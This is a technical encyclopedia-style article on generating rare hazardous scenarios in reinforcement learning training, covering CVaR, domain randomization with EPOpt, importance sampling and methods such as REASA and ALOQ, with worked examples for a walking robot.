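# Adversarial generation of rare hazardous scenarios during reinforcement learning training

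## Why rare hazards are missing from training

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward for what follows, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Adversarial generation of rare hazardous scenarios is a family of additions to this procedure that make dangerous situations occur in training far more often than they would by chance. Engineers can deliberately sample such situations, replay old failures, or train a second program that is rewarded for making the agent fail. These methods matter most in fields such as driving, robotic surgery and finance, where one failure can outweigh a long record of good performance.

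A reinforcement learning agent changes its behaviour only in response to what happens in training, and a hazard that occurs once in a million runs will usually not occur there. Training therefore needs to include deliberately generated hazards.

### Agents, scenarios and the nominal distribution

A walking robot exposed to gusts of wind follows a *policy*, a rule that turns sensor readings into motor commands. Training adjusts the numbers in that rule. Engineers usually train the robot in a *simulator*, a program that computes how bodies move under given forces, where falls don't damage the robot. An *episode* is one run, from a starting pose until the robot falls or time runs out. Its *return* is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards often discounted slightly. Standard reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest average return.

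Each episode needs settings, such as the robot's starting pose and mass, the friction of the floor, and the wind. A *scenario* is one complete choice of the settings the simulator lets the trainer control, and the *scenario space* is the set of all scenarios. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the formal counterpart, the contextual Markov decision process, as a collection of related tasks in which a "context", such as a seed or a list of parameters, determines which task the agent faces. The context can include the seed for chance events during the episode, so a gust that hits the robot mid-stride is also part of the scenario.

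The *nominal distribution* gives the probability of each scenario in training before any method alters it. Designers usually want it to resemble the conditions of use. *Towards Torque-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) describes training the Unitree B1, a four-legged robot, in 4,096 simulated environments at once. Foot friction, mass, starting joint positions and starting velocities vary at random by 5 to 20%. Every 10 to 15 seconds the simulator imitates a push by setting the robot's linear velocity to a value between −0.5 and 0.5 metres per second, so the robot cannot learn from pushes outside that range.

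### How often a rare hazard turns up

If a gust strong enough to topple the robot occurs in one episode out of a million, the probability of at least one such gust in n episodes is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ, or about 9.5% for 100,000 episodes. In roughly nine out of ten training runs of that length, the robot never encounters one, and it learns the same policy it would have learned if such gusts were impossible. A 95% chance of at least one gust requires about three million episodes.

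Random testing also tends to miss rare failures. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) point out that confidence in a failure rate below ε requires at least 1/ε episodes of ordinary random testing. In their example, a car maker that considers even one crash per 100 million miles too many would have to drive at least 100 million test miles. They also trained a simulated humanoid for about 300,000 episodes, and it still fell about once every 110,000 episodes.

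Brute force can reach a one-in-a-million hazard if the episodes are short and the simulator needs little compute. With 4,096 environments in parallel, three million episodes take only about 730 per environment. Parallel simulation helps much less with a one-in-a-billion hazard. The robot may also learn very little from a single encounter. Early in training it would probably have fallen even without the gust, and later the gust adds only one correction to the policy among a great many from calm weather.

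An experiment with rare rewards, though not rare hazards, suggests that scarcity harms learning even when the total number of important events stays the same. In *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events*, Ecoffet, André and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to choose partners for a joint task, where most candidates were unwilling whatever the agent did. As they made willing partners rarer, they lengthened the episodes to keep the expected number of meetings with willing partners at 100. Policy gradient learning, the common method of adjusting a policy's parameters to increase return, still got markedly worse, while an evolutionary method that compared whole policies by their total score did not.

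### Conditional value at risk

One natural response is to leave the sampling alone and make the objective more cautious. The usual choice is *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR: the mean return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. With α at 1%, the agent tries to improve the average of its worst one episode in a hundred. At α = 100% CVaR is the ordinary average, and as α shrinks towards zero it approaches the worst outcome that has any probability of occurring. (Papers on finance often count losses instead of returns, so that the bad tail is the upper one.)

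CVaR has a second definition, its dual form, which gives the same number by another route. Write P(ω) for the probability of an outcome ω and Z(ω) for its return. Then

CVaR_α(Z) = the minimum over ξ of Σ P(ω) ξ(ω) Z(ω),

subject to 0 ≤ ξ(ω) ≤ 1/α for every outcome, and Σ P(ω) ξ(ω) = 1.

Here ξ is a set of factors by which an imaginary opponent rescales the probabilities to make the average as low as possible. Each factor can be at most 1/α, which is 100 when α = 1%, and the rescaled probabilities must sum to one. The opponent does best by applying the full factor to the worst outcomes, starting with the lowest, until their rescaled probabilities sum to one, and giving all other outcomes zero probability. The rescaled outcomes then make up the worst 1% of the original distribution, so the two definitions agree.

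Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, extended this to sequences of decisions. The opponent rescales the probability of each step from one state to the next, and the product of the factors along any one path may not exceed 1/α. The highest expected cost the opponent can cause equals the CVaR of the total cost. They took this as a further reason to use CVaR, because an agent that minimizes it is also protected against errors in its model of the world. An important limit is that this protection covers only the kind of error the opponent is allowed to introduce.

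### The never-sampled objection

The opponent can only multiply the probabilities in the nominal distribution by factors no larger than 1/α, so if that distribution gives the toppling gust a probability of zero, the rescaled probability is also zero. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions in Markov Decision Processes*, note in passing that the factors affect only events of nonzero probability. The protection that Chow and colleagues proved therefore covers a model that puts the probability of a gust at one in ten thousand when the truth is one in a thousand, but not a model with no gusts. Lowering α does not help, because even as α approaches zero, CVaR approaches only the worst outcome that can occur under the model.

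The *never-sampled objection* is that a risk-averse objective cannot guard against an outcome that is absent from the agent's samples or model. In practice nobody knows the exact distribution of returns, so the training program estimates CVaR from sampled episodes. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard procedure, which is to run a batch of episodes, keep the fraction α with the lowest returns, and improve the policy on those alone. A gust that is possible but did not occur in the batch has zero weight in that calculation, just as an impossible one would.

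The first of two partial replies comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that infers the size of very large losses from the pattern of moderately large ones. In *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) fit a standard curve, the generalized Pareto distribution, to all losses above a threshold, calculate the CVaR from the fitted curve, and train a neural network to reduce it. If a statistical test rejects the curve at every threshold, they use the ordinary estimate instead. They tested the method mainly on hedging, which means trading to offset the risk of a financial contract. The resulting policies behaved much like ordinary CVaR policies in normal markets and lost less in extreme ones.

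For the robot, this could work if stronger wind produced steadily worse stumbles, because stumbles in moderate gusts would then help predict those in severe ones. It would not work for a hazard that has no effect on the milder losses. The policy is also still corrected using episodes that took place, so the fitted curve can make the robot more careful about the stumbles it has had, but it contains no information about how to stay upright in a gust it has not met.

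The other reply is that CVaR is only one way of being cautious. *Distributionally robust optimization* chooses the decision that does best under the worst distribution in some set. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), a review of the field, uses the term "popping" for when a scenario has zero nominal probability but positive probability in the worst case. This cannot happen if the set is defined by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares distributions through the ratios of their probabilities. But a set defined by Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move from one outcome to another, can place weight on any outcome, as *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) explains.

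So the objection applies to CVaR and its close relatives, but not to every cautious objective. To give weight to an unseen gust, however, the training program needs the return the robot would get in it. For a walking robot, the obvious way to find that return is to simulate the gust, which means the engineers are generating hazards.

### Absence and dilution

A hazard can also be fully known and still hardly count. Suppose that an ordinary episode returns 100, an episode with the gust returns −10,000, and the gust has its probability of one in a million. The worst 1% of outcomes then consists of the gust, with probability 0.000001, and ordinary episodes, with probability 0.009999. Its mean is

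(0.000001 × (−10,000) + 0.009999 × 100) / 0.01 = 98.99.

The catastrophe lowers the objective by 1.01 points, to 98.99. Suppose a sturdier gait removed the danger but reduced the return of every episode by two points, to 98. An agent with a 1% CVaR objective would reject that gait, even with perfect knowledge of the gust. The hazard is included and the calculation is exact, but ordinary episodes among the worst 1% dilute the catastrophe's effect on the average.

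A smaller α concentrates the objective on the gust, but it also leaves fewer episodes to learn from:

| α | Exact CVaR | Episodes used, out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (plain average) | 99.99 | 100,000 |
| 1% | 98.99 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 89.90 | 100 |
| 0.01% | −1.00 | 10 |
| 0.0001% | −10,000 | fewer than one |

Deo and Murthy (2023), in *Importance Sampling for Minimization of Tail Risks*, give the general rule that the number of samples needed is inversely proportional to the tail fraction. They cite a portfolio of 100 stocks for which an investor would need about 14 years of observations to get within 10% of the best achievable CVaR, even at a tail fraction of one in forty.

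Estimates from 100,000 sampled episodes never equal the true CVaR at 1%, which is 98.99. The estimate is 100 if the sample contains no gust and 89.90 if it contains one. Most training runs therefore miss the danger entirely, and a minority overstate it about tenfold.

Absence and dilution respond to different remedies. Designers can counter dilution by lowering α or raising the penalty. Changing the gust's return to −1,000,000, for example, lowers the 1% CVaR from 98.99 to about −0.01. Neither change helps if the gust never occurs during training, because the agent never incurs the penalty. Making the gust occur more often addresses both problems.

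### Rare, excluded and inexpressible hazards

How much a hazard generator can achieve depends on why the hazard was missing from training. A *rare hazard*, such as a one-in-a-million gust, has a small but positive probability under the nominal distribution, so more episodes would eventually produce it.

An *excluded hazard* is one that the simulator could represent but that the nominal distribution never draws. The *XML Reference* for MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator, lists wind as a global option. If trainers leave wind at zero, gusts are excluded, and even a billion episodes will not contain one. For the B1, a push to one metre per second is excluded in the same way. *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) formally distinguishes the full set of parameters that a simulator accepts from the smaller set used in training,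 and calls scenarios outside the smaller set "out-of-context". Trainers can expand the smaller set when they choose. For the Unitree G1, a humanoid, *ADAPT* (2026) reports 15,000 iterations of plain walking, followed by 20,000 in which the simulator also applied external forces to the torso and the ends of the limbs.

An *inexpressible hazard* is one that no setting of the simulator can represent. If the simulator models the ground as perfectly rigid, no choice of parameters will make the robot's foot sink into mud. Such hazards are close to the "unknown unknowns" described in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017), the aspects of the world that a system's models do not capture. In slides for a talk that year, Dietterich (2017) listed risk-sensitive objectives under robustness to model errors and put unmodeled phenomena under a separate heading, which fits the never-sampled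 objection well. His division has no obvious place for excluded hazards, which the simulator can represent but training leaves out.

An agent's training experience is the same whether a hazard was excluded or was merely rare and never occurred, but the remedies differ. Engineers can oversample a rare hazard and then correct for the oversampling, provided that the altered distribution still covers whatever matters under the nominal one. The same correction would remove an excluded hazard's contribution, because it multiplies by the hazard's nominal probability, which is zero. Somebody therefore has to decide that the hazard belongs in training. A hazard that the simulator cannot represent requires a different simulator or experience from outside the current one.

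### The loop that the methods share

Methods for producing hazards use quite different mechanisms but run the same loop. A *generator*, which can be anything from a fixed sampling rule to a neural network, proposes a scenario, and the agent acts in it for an episode. The training program computes a score from the episode, then updates the agent, the generator or both. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) calls the agent a "student" and scenarios "levels". In its pseudocode, the score from the student's episode becomes the generator's reward, and both learn from each round.

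The score determines which scenarios the generator favors. *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) lists the main options. A constant score makes the generator sample scenarios at random. The negative of the agent's return rewards the generator for any failure, including failures in scenarios that no agent could survive. *Regret*, the best return achievable in a scenario minus the agent's return, is meant to avoid rewarding those impossible scenarios. If no robot could survive a gust, the best possible robot would do no better than the actual one, so the regret would be zero.

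Some generators supply a fixed set of scenarios. In *closed-loop training*, the generator keeps adapting to the agent, because the conditions that cause trouble change as the agent improves. A robot that has learned to brace against wind from the side may still fall when a gust comes from behind, and a generator that kept producing side winds would waste episodes. The designers decide beforehand what the generator may adjust. If they let it change the wind's direction but not its strength, training will never include stronger gusts, however long it runs.

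## Training on the worst draws of a randomized simulator

The simplest generator draws scenarios at random from wide ranges. In *domain randomization*, the training program redraws the simulator's parameters at the start of every episode, so the walking robot may be heavy in one episode and light in the next, on a rough or slick floor. Engineers use the technique because no simulator matches a real machine exactly, and a policy trained in a single simulator tends to depend on that simulator's quirks. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) lists the usual choices: mass, center of mass, friction, motor strength and delay, sensor noise, and external pushes. If the task depends on vision, engineers typically vary textures, lighting or the camera's field of view, according to *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized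 LQR Synthesis* (2026). The B1's training, which made small random changes to mass and friction, was domain randomization over narrow ranges.

Widening a range can bring an excluded hazard into training. It does not give that hazard any extra weight once it is there.

### Why the average neglects bad draws

The usual objective is the average return over all the simulators the program might draw:

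J(π) = E over ξ ~ ρ of [ E( Σ γᵗ rₜ | π, ξ ) ].

Here π is the policy, ξ is one set of parameters drawn from the distribution ρ, rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is the discount on later rewards. The inner expectation averages over chance events within an episode.

Suppose one gait earns a return of 3,500 in 95% of simulators and 1,000 in the other 5%, where the robot falls. A second gait earns 3,300 in all of them, and the robot never falls. Training that maximizes the average return selects the first gait, which averages 3,375. Training that maximizes the average over the worst 10% of simulators would select the second, because the first averages only 2,250 there.

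Bad combinations are also rare. If a robot falls only when four independent parameters all land in the worst tenth of their ranges, one draw in 10,000 can make it fall. A run of 48,000 episodes would contain about five such draws.

### How EPOpt works

Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, replaced the average with CVaR over the randomized simulators. Their algorithm starts from a *source distribution*, which expresses the engineers' beliefs about the machine they want to control, called the target. Each training iteration then has four steps:

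1. Draw N sets of parameters from the source distribution. The experiments used N = 240.
2. Run the current policy for one episode in each of the N simulators.
3. Find the ε-percentile of the N returns. With ε = 0.1, this is the return that separates the worst tenth from the rest.
4. Discard every episode above that percentile and update the policy on the remainder, which is 24 episodes when ε = 0.1.

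Setting ε = 1 keeps every episode, which gives ordinary domain randomization. The formal objective concerns the simulators with the worst *average* return, but the algorithm ranks single episodes, so it can also keep an episode that went badly in an easy simulator because of an unlucky start.

An outer loop refits the source distribution. The engineers run the policy on the target and record the resulting motion. The program then weights each of many sampled parameter sets by multiplying the probability of the recorded motion under that set by the set's prior probability, and dividing by the probability of sampling the set. It fits a new source distribution to the weighted sets, and training resumes.

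Rajeswaran and colleagues tested this loop with another simulated hopper, a one-legged robot, as the target. Its mass and friction were far from most of the source distribution. After five episodes on the target, the policy achieved a return above 2,500, which roughly means hopping for the whole episode without falling. They estimated that learning on the target from scratch would take more than 20,000 episodes to match the policy they had after 11.

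Refitting makes the simulator more accurate but may make hazards rarer in training. The method treats the parameters as fixed properties of the target, so if wind strength were one of them, a few calm episodes would shift the distribution toward calm weather.

### The locomotion experiments

The experiments used the hopper and a two-legged running robot called the half-cheetah, both simulated in MuJoCo. In the first experiment, hoppers trained at a single torso mass of 3, 6 or 9 became unstable at even slightly different masses. A hopper trained with EPOpt on masses spread around 6 succeeded at almost every mass tested.

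A second experiment varied four of the hopper's parameters: torso mass from 3 to 9, ground friction from 1.5 to 2.5, joint damping from 1 to 4, and armature (a measure of joint inertia) from 0.5 to 1.5. Training took 200 iterations of 240 episodes, or 48,000 in all. Rajeswaran and colleagues then tested the policies on a grid of parameter values, with these returns:

| Training | Mean | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median |
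|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator, mean parameters | 1,710 | 352 | 414 | 1,323 |
| ε = 1 (plain average) | 3,224 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 3,461 |
| ε = 0.5 | 3,122 | 984 | 1,196 | 3,430 |
| ε = 0.1 | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,286 |
| ε = 0.05 | 2,889 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,939 |

Most of the gain in mean return came from randomization itself. Discarding the better episodes at ε = 0.1 then lowered the mean by about 5% but more than doubled the 10th percentile. Milder settings did not help, and at ε = 0.5 the 10th percentile was lower than with the plain average. Even at ε = 0.1, at least one test in twenty had a return of 1,618 or less, well below the level that indicates steady hopping. The percentiles come from a grid of parameter values that may be weighted differently from the source distribution, so they are not failure rates under that distribution.

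### What discarding episodes costs

With ε at 1%, only two or three of the 240 episodes would remain for each update. Greenberg and colleagues calculated that if the program could draw episodes directly from the worst fraction α, and knew the cutoff accurately, the variance of its estimated policy update would fall to at most α times its former value. At α = 1%, that is at least a hundredfold reduction for the same number of episodes.

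A strict percentile can also stop learning. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success" and illustrate it with a maze. The agent gains 16 points for reaching the goal and loses one for each step, up to 32. The short route crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard takes an average of 32 points. The long route has the better CVaR. But the worst 5% of a batch are usually episodes in which the agent met the guard or never reached the goal, so training discards any successful trip by the long route before the update.

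Learning can stop completely when many episodes tie for the lowest return. The standard method weights each kept episode by how far its return lies below the percentile. If α is 5% and a quarter of episodes share the lowest return, that distance is normally zero for every kept episode, so the policy does not change and the next batch comes from the same policy. Greenberg and colleagues show that, with 400 episodes per batch, the chance of escaping within a million updates is less than one in ten million. In their maze, even more episodes tied, since as many as 90% of the standard method's episodes reached neither the guard nor the goal.

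Rajeswaran and colleagues had encountered the same problem in practice. Small values of ε made learning unstable from the start, which they attributed to updates that punished bad episodes and left too little exploration to find good ones. They therefore used ε = 1 for the first 100 of their 200 iterations, whereas Greenberg and colleagues lower the fraction gradually. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) addresses the problem by adding a term for the percentile itself to the CVaR objective, and tests this method on a version of the same maze.

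A related effect appears in planning, where a program compares candidate actions in simulation before each move. In *On Surprising Effects of Risk-Aware Domain Randomization for Contact-Rich Sampling-based Predictive Control*, Esteban, Li and colleagues (2026) had a planner push a T-shaped block to a target position and scored each candidate across several randomized simulators. The planner generally performed worst when it used each candidate's worst score, and best or nearly so when it used the best score. They explain that useful contact with the block is hard to find, and candidates that achieve it in only some simulators get poor worst-case scores. The experiment covered one task with 20 trials per setting and involved no policy learning, so it is only suggestive for training.

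### Who chooses the ranges

Everything so far depends on the parameter ranges, which leave out conditions the robot will meet if they are too narrow. If they are too wide, the policy may become slow and cautious even on the robot it was meant for, and implausible combinations can teach it the wrong behavior, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* warns. It recommends measuring the real system first and randomizing only what remains uncertain. *A Distributional Treatment of Real2Sim2Real for Object-Centric Agent Adaptation* (2025) similarly infers a parameter distribution for handling flexible objects from real observations, instead of using a wide uniform one.

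Other methods adjust the distribution as the agent improves. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) introduced *automatic domain randomization*, which generates simulators of steadily increasing difficulty. A policy trained only in simulation then manipulated a Rubik's cube with a real five-fingered hand. *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (2023) presents DORAEMON, which spreads the distribution as widely as it can while keeping the agent's success rate above a threshold. *Shaping Laser Pulses with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies DORAEMON with the original threshold of 50%. Because the threshold applies to average success, an agent could meet it and still fail every time in one rare region of the distribution.

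Recent evidence for learned ranges is mixed. In *Curriculum Generation under Structured Parametric Environments for Robust Navigation Policies*, Ray (2026) trained a racing car and a two-legged walker while raising the upper limits on difficulty settings such as road curvature and obstacle frequency. The program raised a limit when its value estimates indicated that this would make the task harder. The best learned version scored 650 on the racing task, against 557 for uniform sampling over the full range and 617 for a schedule that widened the range at a constant rate. But the constant-rate schedule produced fewer collisions (0.39 per test against 0.60). Without a term to limit abrupt changes, the learned version scored only 448. Ray also set the outermost limits by hand.

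### Predicting the worst draws

EPOpt has to run an episode to find out whether it was bad. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 train a second network to predict the policy's return from the simulator's parameters. They draw a large pool of candidate parameter settings, predict the return for each, and run only those with the lowest predicted returns. *Fast and Robust* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a pool 64 times the size of the training batch, which approximates training on the worst 1.6% of draws without simulating the rest.

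When batches are selected purely by predicted difficulty, the batch narrows to one small region of parameters as the pool grows, because the largest predicted losses tend to lie close together. Qu and colleagues saw an earlier method's performance collapse on a walking task when the pool was only eight times the size of the batch. They added a bonus for batches whose parameter sets lie far apart, and tested it on three tasks from Mehta and colleagues' 2020 work on *active domain randomization*, an earlier method that learns which parameters to sample. One of these tasks was Lunar Lander, a game of landing a spacecraft, with engine strength varied between simulators. Its return over the worst 10% of simulators was 73% higher than with training that maximizes average return.

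*Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (Wen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compared these predictors with methods that, like EPOpt, run the draws before selecting the worst. On Lunar Lander, two objectives meant to improve performance in the tail lowered it. Average-return training scored 185.5 over the worst 10% of simulators, while training on the worst draws scored 96.8 and a distributionally robust objective, which gives more weight to the worst-performing groups of simulators, scored 93.7. Qu and colleagues, who saw the same weakness, suggest that these methods explore too little with a fixed batch size. On the other four tasks, however, training on the worst draws beat average-return training in the tail.

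Wen and colleagues' own predictor scored 265.8 on Lunar Lander. Earlier versions estimated how hard simulators were for the current policy, then used those estimates to train the next one. Their predictor corrects for this delay, because a policy update can change which simulators are hardest.

### Inside and outside the ranges

All these methods change how much training focuses on bad combinations of parameter values within the chosen ranges, but none produces an episode outside those ranges. EPOpt's refitting can change the values of listed parameters, but it cannot add a missing parameter such as wind.

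A policy may work in some conditions absent from its training. Rajeswaran and colleagues trained a hopper with its torso mass fixed at 6 while friction, damping and armature varied, then tested it at other masses. It handled a broad range of masses, though not as broad as when mass also varied in training. They compared it with a hopper trained in one fixed simulator, so the test does not separate the effect of discarding episodes from that of randomization. Qu and colleagues trained the lander on engine strengths from 4 to 20 and tested it from 1 to 4 and from 20 to 23. Of the methods compared, theirs lost the least return, particularly with engine strengths below 4. Both tests changed a familiar kind of parameter, and the second went only three units past each end of the training range.

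In *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020) assume that the target environment will generally lie outside the training distribution. They trained an agent to balance poles of length 0.4 to 0.8 and tested it on poles as long as 2.5. Their agent plans cautiously in the new environment, using models that estimate how uncertain each outcome is, rather than relying on a wider range of training conditions.

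EPOpt can also miss a rare hazard inside the ranges, because it selects episodes only after drawing them.

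## Oversampling rare events and correcting for it

Engineers who control the simulator can add a gust whenever they like instead of waiting for one to occur at random. But an average over such episodes reflects far windier conditions than the robot will meet. *Importance sampling* removes this distortion. The training program draws scenarios from a *proposal distribution*, which makes hazards more common, and multiplies each result by an *importance weight*, the scenario's nominal probability divided by its proposal probability.

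### How the correction works

Write p(x) for the nominal probability of scenario x, q(x) for its proposal probability, and f(x) for the return. Then

nominal average = Σ p(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x) / q(x)] · f(x).

The second step multiplies and divides by q(x). The last sum is the expected weighted return when scenarios come from q, so the average weighted return over any number of sampled episodes has the nominal average as its expected value. Deo and Murthy apply the same identity to CVaR by weighting the amount by which each sampled loss exceeds a threshold.

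The division makes sense only where q(x) is positive. The *support condition* requires the proposal to give positive probability to every scenario that contributes to the nominal average, meaning every x for which p(x)f(x) is not zero. If a proposal includes side winds but no tailwinds, the estimate converges to the nominal average minus the tailwinds' contribution, and running more episodes makes the estimate more precise without removing this error. This omission also lowers the average weight, which should be one, by the nominal probability of the missing scenarios. For a one-in-a-million hazard, the shortfall is one millionth, which is too small to notice.

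A proposal can also satisfy the condition but work badly. If it draws some scenario a thousand times less often than the nominal distribution does, each draw of that scenario has a weight of 1,000 and can outweigh the rest of the batch. A common safeguard is to take a fixed share of the draws from the nominal distribution. With a share of 10%, no weight can exceed 10.

### A hazard with probability 1 in 10,000

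A hazard with probability 1 in 10,000 per episode occurs once on average in 10,000 nominal episodes, with a standard deviation of about one. The relative standard error of its estimated probability is therefore about 100%, and the hazard never occurs in 37% of 10,000-episode runs.

If the proposal draws the hazard half the time, about 5,000 episodes contain it, with a standard deviation of 50. Each counts as 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, of an occurrence. The estimate is still correct on average, and its relative standard error falls to 50/5,000, or 1%. Nominal sampling would need 100 million episodes to be as precise.

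The estimate of average return does not automatically improve as well. With the same returns as in the earlier gust example, 100 for an ordinary episode and −10,000 for one with the hazard, the true average is 98.99. Ordinary episodes now have a weight of about 2, and the weighted average moves up and down with the number of them that the program happens to draw. For 10,000 episodes, the standard errors are:

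| Sampling | Error of the hazard's probability | Error of the average return |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 100% | 1.01 |
| Hazard in half of episodes | 1% | 1.01 |
| Hazard in about 1% of episodes | 10% | 0.20 |
| Hazard in half of episodes, normalized weights | 2% | 0.02 |

Drawing the hazard half the time makes the estimate of its probability a hundred times more precise but leaves the estimate of the average return just as noisy. The estimate in the last row is divided by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on learning from recorded data, notes that this normalization introduces a bias but can greatly reduce the variance, and the estimate still converges to the right value. The gain is so large here only because all ordinary episodes return exactly 100. If their returns had a standard deviation of 20, the error in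 the last row would be about 0.28.

The ideal proposal would draw each scenario in proportion to its nominal probability times the size of its return. If all returns had the same sign, the estimate would then have no variance, but building that proposal requires already knowing the average being estimated. For cases where the distribution and the loss formula are known, Deo and Murthy describe an approximation that finds the most likely ways for the loss to exceed the threshold and centers one part of the proposal on each. The cross-entropy method instead fits the proposal to sampled failures.

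### Corrected and uncorrected training

The program can multiply each episode's contribution to the policy update by its importance weight. The agent then still maximizes ordinary expected return, and a well-chosen proposal distribution reduces noise in the updates without changing that objective. If the program leaves the weights out, the agent learns to maximize expected return in an environment where hazards are common.

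In the earlier example, a sturdy gait always returns 98, while a faster one returns 100 in calm air and −10,000 in a gust. If the nominal probability of a gust is 1 in 10,000, the fast gait's expected return is 98.99, so corrected training favors it however heavily gusts are oversampled. Without correction, and with a gust in half of all episodes, the fast gait averages −4,950 and training selects the sturdy one. Even raising the gust's probability to 2 in 10,000 would reverse the choice.

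Leaving out the correction has the same effect on the objective as multiplying the return of every gusty episode by 5,000 and the return of every calm episode by about 0.5. For the fast gait, −4,950 is also the CVaR at α = 0.02%, because gusts make up half of its worst 0.02% of episodes. Uncorrected oversampling is therefore a kind of risk aversion, and designers set its strength, perhaps unintentionally, when they choose the proposal distribution.

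Correction suits a system that will run many times, if its designers trust the nominal probabilities and the reward reflects how bad a failure is. A telecommunications company that can put a price on each outage roughly fits this description. Uncorrected training makes more sense if nobody knows how likely the hazard is, or if a failure is worse than its penalty implies. It is also the only one of the two methods that can train a system on an excluded hazard, because correction gives that hazard an importance weight of zero.

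The two objectives conflict less if the agent can perceive the hazard. A robot that senses a gust can brace for it and walk fast the rest of the time. The best response to each situation then does not depend on how often the situation arises, so leaving out the correction mostly gives the robot more practice at bracing. The conflict remains for decisions the robot must make before it senses the gust, such as how wide a stance to keep in calm air.

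### Rare events in value learning

Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, built the correction into value learning, which estimates the expected return from each state, called the state's value. They assume that at each step a rare event occurs with a small known probability ε, whatever the agent does, and that the simulator lets the trainer change this probability and nothing else. Their algorithm, REASA, works as follows:

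1. Set the proposal probability of the rare event to one half in every state.
2. At each step, let the policy choose an action, then decide by the proposal probability whether the event occurs.
3. Compute the weight. It is ε divided by the proposal probability if the event occurred, and (1 − ε) divided by (1 − the proposal probability) if it did not.
4. Multiply the reward plus the discounted value of the next state by this weight, and move the current state's estimated value toward the result.
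5. Keep running estimates of how much rare events and normal steps each contribute to the value. Set the new proposal probability to the rare events' share of the two contributions, ignoring signs.

The algorithm also keeps the proposal probability slightly above zero and slightly below one, so the support condition always holds. In the example with returns of 100 and −10,000, the hazard contributes 1 to the average in absolute terms and ordinary episodes contribute 99.99, so the rule in step 5 would draw the hazard about 1% of the time. This cuts the error of the average return to a fifth.

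Frank and colleagues first tested REASA on small random environments in which a transition with probability 1 in 1,000 brought a reward of around 10,000. They compared it with TD(λ), a standard value-learning method without oversampling, and gave TD(λ) 2,300 steps for each step of REASA, enough for a roughly 90% chance of seeing at least one rare event. REASA's estimates were still more accurate, and they nearly matched those of an earlier method that requires knowledge of, and control over, every transition probability in the environment.

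The second test was a network linking ten North American cities, where each link failed about once every four years and undelivered traffic incurred a large penalty every hour. A simple fixed policy built the cheapest kind of network, a tree, in which any single link failure cuts off some cities. Under REASA, the failure rate settled at about once every 54 days per link. REASA's estimate of the policy's value converged quickly, while TD(λ)'s fluctuated widely and reached the same value only in longer runs.

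The policy stayed fixed in both tests, so REASA measured how much the fragile network would cost but did not learn to build a better one. REASA also assumes that hazards are independent of the agent's actions, which rules out many important cases, such as a skid caused by driving too fast. It also needs ε in advance, and although Frank and colleagues mention learning ε from data, they expect this to be difficult in practice.

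### Adjusting the policy and the proposal together

As in other closed-loop training, the proposal distribution has to change as the policy does. In *OFFER*, Ciosek and Whiteson (2017) therefore optimize the policy together with a proposal distribution over *environment variables*, their term for scenario settings that chance determines in the real world, such as unusual wind that can crash a helicopter. The algorithm adjusts the proposal as trials accumulate, while importance weights keep the policy's objective based on the nominal distribution. They proved that the algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy, one that no small change would improve, and found that it learned better and faster than an ordinary policy gradient method.

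Paul, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues (2016), in *Alternating Optimisation and Quadrature for Robust Control*, point out that OFFER assumes the environment variable affects only the initial state, because the importance sampling estimates become unstable otherwise. Their own method, ALOQ, does without importance weights. It fits a statistical model, a Gaussian process, that predicts the return for any combination of policy and environment setting and also gives the uncertainty of each prediction. Each round then has four steps:

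1. Average the model's predictions over the nominal distribution of environment settings, and choose a policy whose average return is high or still very uncertain.
2. Choose the environment setting whose simulation would most reduce the uncertainty about that policy's average.
3. Simulate the pair and add the result to the model.
4. Take the policy that now has the best predicted average, choose a setting for it in the same way, and simulate that pair too.

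ALOQ corrects for oversampling in the first step, where the averaging weights each setting by its nominal probability, however often that setting is simulated. Unlike REASA, it does not require the hazardous settings to be specified. It does require a list of the variables, their probabilities, and a return that the model can fit. Returns change abruptly at the edge of a hazard, so Paul and colleagues stretch and compress the inputs before fitting. Computation grows with the cube of the number of simulations, which limits ALOQ to problems that need few simulations.

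They tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target. In one task the arm might hit a wall whose position was uncertain, and in the other some angles of the first joint had a 5% chance of breaking it. The final expected costs, as medians of 20 runs, were:

| Method | Collision task | Breakage task |
|---|---|---|
| ALOQ | 8.9 | 7.7 |
| ALOQ with randomly drawn settings | 16.4 | 15.4 |
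| Standard Bayesian optimization, random settings | 40.0 | 100.6 |
| REINFORCE (policy gradient) | 32.3 | 94.5 |
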